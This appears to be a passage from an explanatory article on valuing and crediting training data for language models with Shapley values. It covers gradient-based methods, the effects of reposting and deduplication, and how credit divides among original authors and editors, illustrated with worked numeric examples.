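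Computing a separate gradient for each document would still be slow. Wang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the products from numbers that training already produces. On GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the simple version ran almost as fast as ordinary training and the version with interactions took about twice as long.

The Shapley value based on retraining measures how a document would change models trained from scratch on many different coalitions. In-Run Data Shapley instead follows the actual training run and removes documents from one update at a time. Every coalition therefore starts each update from weights that everybody's earlier data helped to set, and a text gets no credit for preparing the model to learn from later texts. Credit also depends on the order of the data. If Dana's bicycle guide comes up early and Eli's overlapping guide comes up late, Dana is likely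 to get more credit for the shared material, and a different shuffle could reverse this.

This can help someone who wants to know about one released model rather than about a training procedure in general. But the developer has to either choose the validation text before training or save intermediate versions of the model and approximate the values later.

#### The pretraining and copyright studies

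Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on the Pile, an open text collection, with copyrighted material removed. When they used a mathematical text for validation, papers from the research archive arXiv accounted for a far larger share of the value than of the data. General web pages helped in the first few updates, then hurt, and their value ended up near zero. The researchers suggest that the model learns basic language from these pages early in training.

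They also trained on a subset of about 10 billion tokens and found that around 16% of the documents had negative values. When they removed these documents and retrained, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer updates. This is good evidence that the scores contain useful information about quality, although a method can identify bad documents without dividing credit accurately among the good ones.

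The copyright study used GPT-4 to rewrite training documents to different degrees, used each rewritten text for validation, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training documents. The comparison methods were an influence function, which estimates the effect of removing one document from the finished model, and BM25, which compares the words in two texts.

| Validation text | In-Run Data Shapley, with interactions | Influence function | BM25 |
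|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that owners should receive royalties even when an output doesn't resemble their work. The bottom row supports the factual part of this claim, that work can influence an output it doesn't resemble. An article about a musician ranked high for a new story about a musician, though the two had almost no wording in common. But its rank of 142 means that about 140 other documents scored higher, and the rank doesn't show how large any of the contributions were. A ranking also can't establish whether this kind of influence entitles an owner to payment.

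#### Dependence on the training method

The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights directly along the gradients. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method, which rescales each step using earlier gradients. Wang and colleagues used the SGD formula as an approximation. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approximation by estimating Shapley values through retraining with each optimizer. The SGD and Adam values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since two estimates for the same optimizer would also differ.

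Within a single Adam run, where the effect of each step could be measured directly, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.84 with the true effects and the Adam formula had one above 0.99. With the Adam formula, GPT-2 Small trained at 95% of normal speed. In a source-finding test on a smaller model with about 1,000 documents, the Adam formula gave partly identical originals an average rank of 3.4, compared with 166 for the SGD formula. The SGD formula had ranked such originals first among 320,000 in the earlier study, so its reliability varies with the set-up.

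### TRAK and LoGra

Other gradient-based methods start from the finished model. An influence function combines the gradient of a training document, the gradient of an output and a correction for how the model's weights interact. The result estimates how the output would change if the developer counted that document slightly less in training and trained the model to convergence again. The obstacle is storing the gradients, because a model with eight billion weights has a gradient of eight billion numbers for every document.

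TRAK deals with this by random projection. It approximates the model's output as a linear function of the weights, then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to perhaps a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the products between gradients. It then computes the scores by solving a regression problem on the shrunken gradients. Wang and colleagues note that TRAK generally has to average over several trained models to work well, which makes it hard to use on large ones.

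Within one layer of a network, a gradient is the product of the signals entering the layer and the error signals coming back. LoGra shrinks both sets of signals before multiplying them, so it never builds the long gradient. A developer can store the short gradients once and reuse them for each new output. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists gradient projection as an efficient way to value language-model data, along with prompting a language model to guess what the gradients would show.

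Neither method calculates a Shapley value. LoGra's scores approximate the effect of small changes to the full dataset, so they have the same weakness as leave-one-out when several documents contain the same material. TRAK approximates datamodels, a method that trains thousands of models on random subsets and fits a linear rule to predict their outputs. Wang and colleagues note that the unregularized version of that rule gives the Banzhaf value if each document has a 50% chance of inclusion. The scores from either method need not add up to the model's total performance, and people can manipulate them. Both methods are better suited to identifying which documents influenced an output than to dividing a fund.

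### Fine-tuning with one run per source

A 2025 method makes exact Shapley arithmetic possible for one late stage of training, when developers take a model that has learned from general text and, often, fine-tune it on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) valued nine sources of such pairs with nine training runs. Training separately on every non-empty coalition of sources would take 511 runs.

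They rely on a form of language-model arithmetic. Suppose the original model finds two replies equally likely. Training on one source makes the first reply three times as likely as the second, and training on another source alone makes it twice as likely. If training reaches its exact optimum each time, training on both sources in turn makes the first reply six times as likely. In terms of logarithms, the changes from separate sources add up:

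log *p*(*S*) = log *p*(base) + the sum, over sources *i* in *S*, of [log *p*(*i*) − log *p*(base)] + a constant for the prompt

Here *p*(*S*) is the probability of a reply after training on the sources in *S*. The researchers can therefore work out how each coalition's model would rank a fixed set of replies. They still have to score all 512 coalitions, but this takes no further training.

Real training doesn't reach an exact optimum, so these predictions were compared with models trained on coalitions of three, six and nine sources. Some runs were also repeated with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. Across four families of models, the prediction error was never more than twice the difference between these repeated runs. That is accurate enough to be useful, but an error of that size could still reverse the order of sources with similar values. The method also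 ranks existing replies and can't write new ones as a coalition's model would, and its arithmetic applies to this type of preference training, not to pretraining on web text.

### A billion contributors

The number of people who contribute to web-scale training data creates a problem that faster algorithms can't solve. Tamine and colleagues derived their 2026 formula for one owner among *I* owners by asking what happens when the owner joins a coalition of *k* others. If the owner's dataset has size *sᵢ* and the average size is *s̄*, the new data make up about *sᵢ* / (*k s̄*) of the enlarged collection. The score therefore changes by about that fraction times *cᵢ*, the rate at which the score rises as the overall mix of data shifts towards the owner's mix. They call *cᵢ* the first-order signal. Averaging over all coalition sizes gives

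φ(*i*) ≈ (*sᵢ* / *s̄*) × *cᵢ* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*I* − 1)) / *I*

The sum in brackets grows like log *I*, which gives the factor log *I* / *I*, and the remaining error is of order 1/*I*.

Most of this cancels across the population. The overall mix is the average of all owners' mixes, weighted by size, so the weighted deviations from it add up to zero. Each owner's signal is proportional to their deviation in a fixed direction, so the average of *sᵢcᵢ* is also zero. If half the owners supply code, the other half supply the same amount of prose, and shifting the mix towards code raises the score, then shifting it towards prose lowers the score at the same rate. With enough owners, the values of those who supply prose would turn negative. An owner whose data resemble the overall mix has a signal near zero and a value of order 1/*I* or less.

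For a billion contributors, log *I* / *I* is about 2 in 100 million, and 1/*I* is 1 in a billion. The second figure doesn't depend on the theorem's assumption that the amount of data is irrelevant, because the efficiency axiom requires the contributors' values to add up to the total score. If that score is at most 1, the average value is at most one billionth.

No benchmark can detect such a difference directly. On a test with 10,000 questions, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.0001, which is about 5,000 times the larger figure. Even the 0.06% that Meta's expert witness dismissed as noise is nearly 30,000 times as large. Suppose the accuracy of retrained models typically varies by a tenth of a percentage point. A developer would then need more than four billion runs with a person's data, and as many without it, just to make the noise in the comparison as small as the difference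 being measured.

Tamine and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for permutation sampling. Their worst-case bound requires far more than *I*² / (log *I*)² random orders for *I* owners before the error is small relative to the value itself. For a billion owners, that formula gives over two quadrillion. Estimates improved faster than the bound implies in their simulation, but it had at most 3,500 owners. A guarantee on absolute error doesn't help, because an estimator could report zero for all billion people and never be wrong by much about any of them. Similarly, Jia and colleagues proved that for learning algorithms that depend very little on any single example, dividing the total equally is a good approximation and takes almost no computing.

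In-Run Data Shapley can produce such tiny numbers without noise because it uses a single training run and doesn't compare it with others. A person's score can be reproduced from that run's records, but a second run on the same data in a different order could produce a different score.

### Small coalitions and larger groups

Averaging over coalitions also brings back the problem of scoring coalitions that are too small to train a language model. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) found that, for ordinary machine-learning tasks, a measure using only small coalitions performs about as well as the full Shapley value. Training on small coalitions takes less compute, but their scores are the least meaningful ones for language models.

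In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) object to filling in these scores with zeros or random numbers because that could distort the results, and to dropping them because that would break the axioms. They propose a size threshold, reasoning that a model trained on very little data performs about as well as one trained on noise, whatever the data contain.

Suppose a model counts as untrained until it has a tenth of the data, at which point it scores 40 out of an eventual 90. In every joining order, one person's data take the collection past that threshold and get credit for all 40 points. If the datasets are all the same size, everyone is equally likely to be that person, so the 40 points are split nearly equally, regardless of what anyone wrote.

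Valuing websites or whole collections instead of individuals eases both problems. Each coalition contains more text, and there are far fewer of them. With 100 owners of equal size, the factor in the asymptotic formula is about 0.05, over two million times its value for a billion owners, so differences between owners can exceed the noise. Computing exact values would still take a long time. The version of the Pile that Wang and colleagues used has 16 parts, which form 65,536 coalitions. They needed four days to train GPT-2 Small on one processor, and at that rate training a model on every coalition would take about 700 years of processor time.

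A developer can value a group in two ways. The first is to treat it as a single player. This keeps the number of coalitions low, but the group's value then depends on how everyone else is grouped, so owners may gain by splitting their data. The second, which Lee and colleagues recommend, is to add up the values of the group's individual items. For a group that holds a fixed share of *n* items, their algorithm estimates this sum with a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than *n*. Estimating each item separately to the same overall accuracy takes roughly *n*² evaluations.

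Either way, the result is one number for the whole site. That number may be enough to work out what a developer owes a forum compared with a newspaper, but not what the forum owes each person who posted there. Dividing the forum's share among them requires either values for individual writers, which are again too small to measure, or a simpler rule such as payment by word count, which the Shapley axioms don't justify.

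## Reposts and other copies

Even exact Shapley values can give credit to the wrong people when contributors copy one another. Cat gets as much credit as Ann for reposting the text once, and her share grows if she reposts it more often. Someone who copies everyone's work can get half of the total credit.

### The duplication result

Suppose *n* people contribute one file each, and somebody then submits an exact copy of every file as a separate contribution. Zheng and colleagues prove that the copies together receive half of the total value. The proof needs only two of the axioms:

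1. Take any coalition that contains neither Dana's file nor the copy of it. Adding either one gives the same training data and therefore the same score.
2. By symmetry, Dana's file and its copy have the same Shapley value, and so do the two files in every other pair.
3. The originals therefore have the same combined value as the copies. By efficiency, the two combined values add up to the total, so each is half of it.

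This argument holds whether or not the copies improve the model. If a second copy of a file never changes any coalition's score, the total stays the same and each original contributor loses exactly half of their value. In a unanimity game that requires *t* files, copying them puts 2*t* files in equivalent positions, so each file's share drops from 1/*t* to 1/(2*t*). By linearity, the same halving occurs in every other game. In the running example, Ann would drop from 20 to 10, Ben from 50 to 25 and Cat from 20 to 10, while the copier would collect 45.

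*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) contains an earlier version of the result. Its example is a data packager, a firm that gathers other people's raw data, refines it and sells the resulting model. The packager could claim half of the value by duplicating the data without refining anything. Its share is exactly half only if each copy counts as a separate player. If the packager submitted copies of all three files in the running example as a single contribution, it would get 30 of the 90 points.

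### Reposting one text many times

Suppose Cat copies only Ann's text but posts it *k* times under different names. Ann's words are then in *k* + 2 files: her own, Ben's and the *k* reposts. The first of these files to join earns the 60 points for the words, and in a random joining order each is equally likely to be first. Under the file counterfactual, Ann and each repost therefore get 60/(*k* + 2), and Ben gets 30 + 60/(*k* + 2).

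| Number of reposts | Ann | Ben | All reposts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| 8 | 6 | 36 | 48 |
| 58 | 1 | 31 | 58 |

If Cat reposts Ann's text eight times, Cat gets 48 and Ann gets 6, even though Cat has written nothing and the model still scores 90. Motives don't affect the result, since Ann would also drop to 6 if eight strangers shared her text because they liked it.

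This pattern holds in any game with diminishing returns, where a file never adds more to a large collection than to a smaller one inside it. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved that if extra copies don't change the score, a copier's total Shapley value never falls as they add copies, and it approaches the score of their data alone. The first copy brings the largest gain, and the limit for Cat is 60.

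Copying increases the copier's total payment because it raises the chance that one of their files joins a coalition early, when it adds most. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a player adds 3 points on average to an empty coalition, 2 to a coalition of one and 1 to a coalition of two. The Shapley value weights these equally, which gives 2. If the player submits a second copy, the weights for the two copies' combined payment become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives 7/3.

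### Independent creation and copying

It might seem that a better rule would simply refuse to pay for repeated text. But repeated text doesn't always come from copying.

Suppose Dana and Eli independently post the same sentence about fixing a slipping bicycle chain. The sentence is worth 40 to the model, so the score is 40 with Dana's file, Eli's file or both. There is a good case for giving each of them 20, since both did the work and either file would have been enough. Some might say the first to publish deserves more, but few would say the other deserves nothing.

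Now suppose that Eli copied the sentence from Dana. The files are the same, so every coalition has the same score as before. Any rule based only on these scores must therefore pay Dana and Eli the same amounts as in the first case. If it pays Eli nothing for copying the sentence, it also pays Eli nothing for writing it independently. More computing power or a better estimator wouldn't help, because the scores don't show whether Eli copied. The author counterfactual uses that information. If Dana had never written anything, Eli would still have supplied a sentence worth 40 in the first case, but nothing in the second.

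Lineage can be hard to establish. Two identical 2,000-word essays almost certainly have a common source, but two people can easily write the same ten-word sentence. Even a long match doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both people copied a press release. Dates help, but the person who published later may have worked independently. Zheng and colleagues propose combining timestamps with provenance links and logs of how data were transformed, for example to count only joining orders in which originals come first. Software can record this information automatically inside a company's production pipeline, but few web pages include it.

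### Rules that resist copying

Several researchers have tried, without using lineage, to remove the reward for copying. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) proposes a market where sellers such as shops could sell foot-traffic records to companies that forecast demand. If two sellers offer identical data, the Shapley value gives each half of the revenue, but if one of them submits a second copy, that seller gets two-thirds.

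Agarwal and colleagues call a payment rule robust to replication if no seller can increase their total payment by copying their own data. They prove that when the market doesn't know which seller submitted each file, no rule can be robust and also pay out all the revenue. In their example, the market divides all the revenue among three identical files, so at least one pair of files must receive two-thirds or more. A seller who owns that pair receives more than the half they would have received without copying.

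They therefore give up full payout. Their rule multiplies each Shapley value by

exp(−λ × the sum of the file's similarities to all other files)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = ln 2, the setting in their proof, every exact copy elsewhere in the market halves a file's payment.

Han and colleagues look instead for semivalues that resist copying, and show that the Banzhaf value does. Under it, a first extra copy leaves the copier's total unchanged, and further copies push the total towards zero. They also propose a Robust Shapley value, which reduces the weight on coalitions with fewer than about half of the other players. The table applies these rules to the running example, assuming that Ben's file counts as half similar to Ann's text and to each repost.

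| Rule | Ann, Ben, Cat with one repost | Total paid | Ann, Ben, Cat with eight reposts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 20, 50, 20 | 90 | 6, 36, 48 | 90 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 7.1, 25, 7.1 | 39.1 | 0.02, 1.59, 0.13 | 1.7 |
| Banzhaf | 15, 45, 15 | 75 | 0.12, 30.12, 0.94 | 31.2 |
| Robust Shapley | 10, 35, 10 | 55 | 0.05, 21.14, 0.38 | 21.6 |

Under the last three rules, Cat would lose money by posting eight copies instead of one, but Ann, who did nothing, would also lose almost all of her payment. Both definitions of robustness depend only on whether the copier gains, so a rule can satisfy them while eliminating the original author's payment.

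The developer could scale the payments up until they total 90, but this can reward copying again. With rescaled Banzhaf values, Cat gets 18 for one repost and 22.5 for two.

Honest contributors lose credit too. If ten cyclists independently post the same tip, worth 40 points to the model, the Banzhaf value gives them less than 1 point between them. This is a poor way to reward people for work that a model has already used. It may suit a developer who is deciding what to buy next, since an eleventh version of the tip would be worthless to them. Agarwal and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their penalty encourages sellers to offer something new.

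#### Changing the utility function

Another approach keeps the Shapley formula but changes how coalitions are scored. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) does this and describes the similarity penalty as a heuristic. In *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues score a dataset by its diversity, without test questions. They treat each data point as a list of numbers and measure how widely the points spread out, which they call volume.

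If data is scored by plain volume, adding copies can raise the score without limit. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues divide the space of possible data points into small cubes and replace the points in each cube with a summary such as their average. Extra points in a cube can still raise the score slightly, but the gain from copying is capped, at about 10% in one setting.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the cubes also have an "over-correcting effect", in which an honest dataset with many similar points loses value. In the strictest version, extra points in a cube count for nothing, so the measure no longer reflects which kinds of data are common. A copier may also avoid the loss of value by adding enough noise to move the copies into other cubes. *OpenDataVal* (2023) points out that volume ignores labels and so can't measure their quality. For text, a right answer and a wrong one could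 therefore get the same score because they use similar words.

Robust volume also solves only part of the problem. It stops a contributor from padding their own dataset with duplicates, but the utility function in the running example already does that, since the model scores 90 regardless of the number of reposts. Cat collects 48 because the Shapley formula divides credit among files and she has eight. When Xu and colleagues repeated the reviews in one provider's hotel dataset ten times, the dataset's Shapley value under robust volume stayed stable, but so did an ordinary Shapley value based on prediction error. Neither result covers a provider who submits the same reviews under ten names.

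*LAVA* (2023) scores data by the distance between the training data and a validation set, each treated as a distribution. Repeating the whole training set five times left this distance unchanged, because the proportions stayed the same. Repeating a single point many times unbalances the collection and increases the distance. This discourages people from duplicating their most valuable item, but the measure also penalises the collection if strangers repost Ann's text eight times.

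### What a repost can contribute

A repost can show that somebody thought a text was worth sharing, even though it adds no words. OpenAI used this kind of signal for WebText, the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2. The company collected only web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, a score based on other users' votes.

Some recent datasets use the number of copies in a similar way. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a web dataset covering more than 1,000 languages. They kept one document from each cluster of near-copies and recorded the cluster's original size. They then repeated some of the remaining documents in the training data, based on cluster size and signs of quality, a step they call rehydration. In tests with small models in nine languages, rehydration improved performance, even in languages where removing duplicates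 had made little difference. The project's public description, *fineweb 2*, reports clear gains from using cluster size for some languages, particularly those with plenty of data.

These results support a link between copying and quality, but a duplicate count includes repeated crawls of the same page, standard notices and spam as well as readers' recommendations. The software company Salesforce published a version of the original FineWeb dataset without exact duplicates. Salesforce says it is reasonable to suppose that text which persists across several crawls is more valuable, but notes that keeping the repeats triples the size of the dataset. The most repeated document occurred 17,049 times, probably due more to automated publishing than to readers' choices.

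Developers can also find better signals of quality than duplicate counts. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that web data filtered for quality contain more partly duplicated documents. But using a quality classifier, a model trained to recognise good text, to choose how often to repeat each document produced better datasets than relying on duplicate counts alone.

When a repost does help a developer select training data, its credit should depend on the improvement it causes. Suppose a developer repeats Ann's text in training because Cat reposted it, and the model's score rises from 90 to 93. Under the author counterfactual, the extra 3 points require both Ann's writing and Cat's choice, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1.5. That seems like fair credit for finding the text, and it is far below the 20 or 48 that Cat gets under the file counterfactual. If the developer's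 classifier would have picked out the text without the repost, Cat gets nothing.

Reposting can also preserve a text. If Ann's website has closed and Cat's copy is the only one left, the developer couldn't have used the text without Cat. The same is true if Ann blocked web crawlers and Cat's repost bypassed the block, but paying Cat would then reward her for overriding Ann's decision. Cat's copy has the same effect on the model in both cases, so a utility function based on test scores can't distinguish them either.

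### Whose copy stays in the training set

If developers calculate credit only after removing duplicates, a step called deduplication, the choice of which copy to keep can decide who gets paid.

Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that compares documents by their five-word sequences. It reduces each document to 14 groups of eight numbers and treats two documents as near-copies if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If the documents have a fraction *s* of their distinct sequences in common, the probability of a match is

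1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This probability is almost 100% when *s* is 0.9 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. If Ben's additions make his version 50% longer than Ann's text, *s* is about two-thirds and the probability is 43%. Chance then largely determines whether the pipeline treats Ben's edit as a separate work or as another copy.

Suppose the pipeline keeps Ben's file and one copy of Ann's text. Ben gets 60, and the other 30 goes to whoever posted the copy that was kept. If that is Cat, Ann is no longer counted as a contributor. If Cat has posted eight copies and the pipeline picks one of the nine identical files at random, Ann gets 30 one time in nine, or 3.3 on average, which is less than the 6 she would get without deduplication. Cat's average falls from 48 to 26.7. Ben's share rises from 36 to 60 because only one other file now shares the credit for Ann's words.

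Real pipelines may follow a fixed rule instead. *Olmo 3* keeps the copy with the latest crawl date, which will tend to favour a recent repost over an older original. Keeping the copy with the earliest date would probably help Ann more often, but a crawl date records when a crawler visited a page, not when its author published it. FineWeb removed duplicates only within each snapshot of Common Crawl, so a page that stayed online for years could remain in the dataset many times. FineWeb2 removed duplicates across all snapshots within each language. If that step keeps Cat's copy, rehydration can then give her file extra weight because Ann's text was popular.

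A developer could avoid this by training on any convenient copy and assigning the credit separately. It would need to keep the addresses and dates of the copies it discards, along with any links between them. The cluster sizes recorded for FineWeb2 give the number of near-copies, but a developer couldn't tell from a count of nine that one of them was Ann's.

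## Edits and chains of edits

Cat's repost adds nothing to the text it copies, so the only dispute is whether she should get anything. Ben's case is harder because he added material worth 30 points, but he needed Ann's text to have something to improve. The Shapley axioms don't determine how much of the 30 belongs to Ann, or whether Ben should earn anything from her 60. Both depend on how we represent the link between the two texts, and three reasonable choices lead to very different payments.

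### Three rules for Ann, Ben and Cat

The file counterfactual gives Ann 20, Ben 50 and Cat 20, as before. Under the author counterfactual, Ben's and Cat's files count only when Ann is present. Ann's words add 60 whenever she joins, so she gets all the credit for that 60. Ben's additions are worth another 30, but only when both Ben and Ann are present, so by symmetry they split the 30 equally. Cat never changes the score and so gets no credit.

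A precedence constraint restricts the joining orders instead of changing the scores. Ann has to join before Ben and Cat, which leaves two of the six orders, Ann-Ben-Cat and Ann-Cat-Ben. In either order, Ann adds 60, Ben adds 30 and Cat adds nothing. The two utility functions give the same result because Ben and Cat never join without Ann.

| Rule | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| File counterfactual | 20 | 50 | 20 |
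| Author counterfactual | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| Precedence constraint | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The label-audit example from Zheng and colleagues shows what separates these rules. If the data alone score *a*, the audited data score *a* + γ, and the audit without any data has an assumed score of *x*, the ordinary Shapley value gives

data: *a* + (γ − *x*)/2, audit: (γ + *x*)/2

The same formula applies to an edit. Without Cat, Ann's text takes the place of the data and Ben's edit takes the place of the audit, so *a* is 60 and γ is 30. The result then depends only on what Ben's contribution would have been worth without Ann.

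| Assumption about Ben without Ann | *x* | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| He contributes nothing | 0 | 75 | 15 |
| He contributes something worth as much as his additions | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| He writes a text of his own worth 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| He still has his whole file | 90 | 30 | 60 |

Each extra point of *x* moves half a point from Ann to Ben. With the precedence constraint, the split is 60 and 30 in every row, because Ben never joins without Ann and so the calculation never uses *x*.

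### Four successive revisions

The gap between the rules widens when people build on one another's work. Suppose four people revise a text one after another. Each version contains all of the previous one and adds material worth 1 point, so the last version scores 4. All four versions are in the training set.

Under the file counterfactual, a coalition's score is that of its latest version. The first author's point is in all four files, so each author gets 1/4. The second author's point is in the last three files, so the last three authors get 1/3 each. The last two authors get 1/2 each for the third point, and the last author gets all the credit for the fourth. The last author's total is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or 25/12.

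Under the author counterfactual, a revision counts only if everyone who worked on the text before it is present. The first point requires only the first author, who gets all of it. The second requires the first two people, who get 1/2 each, the third requires three, who get 1/3 each, and the fourth requires all four, who get 1/4 each. These are the same fractions, but the first author now gets a share of every point and so has the largest total.

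With precedence constraints, only one order is possible, and each person adds 1.

| Rule | First author | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File counterfactual | 1/4 | 7/12 | 13/12 | 25/12 |
| Author counterfactual | 25/12 | 13/12 | 7/12 | 1/4 |
| Precedence constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top row follows the arithmetic of the airport game, a standard example in cooperative game theory. Several airlines share the cost of a runway long enough for the largest plane. The Shapley value divides the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the airlines whose planes need it, so the airline with the largest plane pays the most. The same rule here divides credit instead of cost. The credit for each added point is split equally among the files that contain it, so the longest file receives the most.

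For a text with 100 such revisions, the file counterfactual gives the last person about 5.19 points and the first person 0.01, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. The author counterfactual reverses this. As measured by the score, everyone did the same amount of work, and they differ only in when they did it.

Edits can also make a text worse. Suppose the fourth person introduces a mistake that lowers the score from 3 to 2. The precedence constraint gives that person −1 and leaves everyone else with 1. The author counterfactual treats the loss as joint, as it would a gain, and subtracts 1/4 from each of the four people's credit. The first three people therefore lose credit for a mistake someone else made later.

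### Paying for work that others build on

The theory behind the author counterfactual comes from research on organisations. *Games with Permission Structures* (Gilles, Owen and van den Brink, 1991) studies games in which some players can veto the actions of others. In its example, a seller values an object at $10 and two buyers value it at $20 and $30. The Shapley value gives the seller $21.67, the $20 buyer $1.67 and the $30 buyer $6.67. If the $20 buyer legally owns the object, the seller needs that buyer's permission to sell it, and the Shapley value gives the seller and the $20 buyer $13.33 each and the $30 buyer $3.33. The $20 buyer's share is eight times as large, although all three valuations are unchanged.

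In the main model of Gilles and colleagues, the conjunctive approach, a player needs permission from every superior. A coalition's score is the original score of its largest part whose members all have the permissions they need. If Ann is the superior of Ben and Cat, a coalition of only Ben and Cat scores 0 because neither has Ann's permission. Applying this rule to every coalition turns the file counterfactual's table into the author counterfactual's table. They also prove that any value that originally required a certain group of people requires that group plus all their superiors under this rule, so Ben's 30 points become a joint product of Ben and Ann.

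An alternative model, the disjunctive approach, requires permission from only one superior. It suits an editor who could have started from either of two independent translations, since losing one wouldn't have prevented the edit. An article that merges two sources needs both, so the conjunctive approach suits it.

The best argument for this rule is that someone whose work makes later work possible deserves a share of the credit for the later work. Ben built on Ann's text, presumably because that was easier or gave a better result than starting from nothing. Some of the most useful texts are useful mainly because other people can extend them. A rule that credits Ann only for what the model learned from her own version would leave out that value.

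The size of her share is harder to justify. Suppose Ann writes a one-line stub worth 1 point and Ben turns it into an article worth 90. The author counterfactual gives Ann 45.5 and Ben 44.5, while precedence gives them 1 and 89. Under the author counterfactual, Ben can't overtake Ann however much he writes. *The Shapley Value and Games with Hierarchies* (Algaba and van den Brink, 2019) lists the axioms that single out the conjunctive rule. One of them, structural monotonicity, requires that a superior get at least as much as anyone directly below them whenever extra contributors never lower a score.

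Under this rule, payments also depend heavily on how far back the record goes. Suppose Ann worked from notes by Fay that would be worth nothing to the model on their own. If the record includes Fay, she gets half of Ann's 60 and a third of Ben's 30, for a total of 40. Ann drops from 75 to 40 and Ben from 15 to 10. Nearly every text draws on earlier texts, so a developer who uses this rule has to decide where to stop, and that decision can affect payments more than the model's test scores do. Under the file counterfactual or a precedence constraint, adding Fay to the record changes nobody's payment, because her notes never change a score.

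### Paying for what each person added

*The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) developed the theory for restricted joining orders. Its rule averages marginal contributions over all equally weighted orders that respect the constraints. The rule keeps efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, but replaces symmetry with an axiom called hierarchical strength. If some value requires everyone in a group, the members share it in proportion to the number of permitted orders in which each is the last of the group to join. Ben always joins after Ann, so he gets all 30 points that require them both.

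The case for this rule is that each person should be paid for the difference they made to what already existed. Ann wrote something worth 60, and Ben then raised its value to 90. Neither number requires guessing what would have happened if Ben had never seen Ann's text. A later editor can't reduce what earlier people earned from a chain, so Ann has no reason to regret that somebody improved her work. The rule also takes little computation, since a chain of four revisions requires four scores instead of fifteen, not counting the empty one.

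Precedence works poorly when contributions are useful only in combination. Suppose Ann writes a list of questions that teaches a model nothing by itself, and Ben publishes a version with answers, worth 40. Precedence gives Ann 0 and Ben 40, even if writing good questions was most of the work. The author counterfactual gives them 20 each, which seems fairer. Having Ben pay Ann for the use of her questions, as a defender of precedence might suggest, would only move the problem of valuing her work from the developer to Ben.

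Precedence also discourages people from making the last small improvements. The first decent explanation of a topic may raise a model's score from 0 to 80, and three careful rewrites may add 2 points each. Paying for each increment favors the first writer, whether or not the rewrites took more skill.

#### Worthless later work can change the shares

A less obvious problem arises when the contributors aren't in a single chain. For example, Dana's questions and Eli's answers are worth 40 points together and nothing separately, and neither person built on the other's work. The 40 points go to whichever of them joins second. Each does so in half of the orders, so each gets 20. If eight people then repost Dana's questions, the constraints require Dana to come before all eight but don't restrict Eli's position. Dana therefore tends to join early, and Eli comes before her in only one of every ten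 permitted orders. Her credit drops to 4 and Eli's rises to 36, while the reposts earn nothing.

Algaba and van den Brink give a general version of this example, in which one of two partners has a line of unproductive players attached to them, and that partner's share shrinks towards zero as the line grows. They describe a correction called the hierarchical solution, which divides jointly made value using only the constraints among the people who made it. It would give Dana and Eli 20 each, however many people reposted the questions. Any scheme that used precedence on web data would need something like this, because otherwise contributors would lose credit when their work was widely reposted.

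### Weights and priorities

The author counterfactual and the precedence constraint both give Ann her own 60. They differ only in how they divide the 30 that requires both her and Ben, and weights allow any division of it. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2022) explain that Shapley proposed giving each player a positive weight and dividing jointly made value in proportion to the weights. In 1987, Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet extended this to allow zero weights. Their weight systems combine positive weights with an ordered list of groups. When people from several groups make something together, only those in the group nearest one end of the list share its value.

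| How Ann and Ben divide the joint 30 | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All to the later contributor | 60 | 30 |
| Weights of 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben | 66 | 24 |
| Equal weights | 75 | 15 |
| All to the source | 90 | 0 |

*The Priority Value for Cooperative Games with a Priority Structure* (Béal, Ferrières and Solal, 2020) proposes the rule used in the bottom row. The rule was designed for problems such as bankruptcy, where some creditors have first claim on the remaining money. It gives each piece of joint value to the people over whom nobody else involved has priority. This protects an original author like Ann only if the utility function already treats Ben's work as dependent on hers. Under the file counterfactual, the joint value of overlapping files is negative, so giving Ann priority makes her bear most of the loss, and the division becomes 0 for Ann, 60 for Ben and 30 for Cat.

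None of these papers identifies the right weights for writers and editors. *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, does show how to check whether a person's judgements fit the framework.

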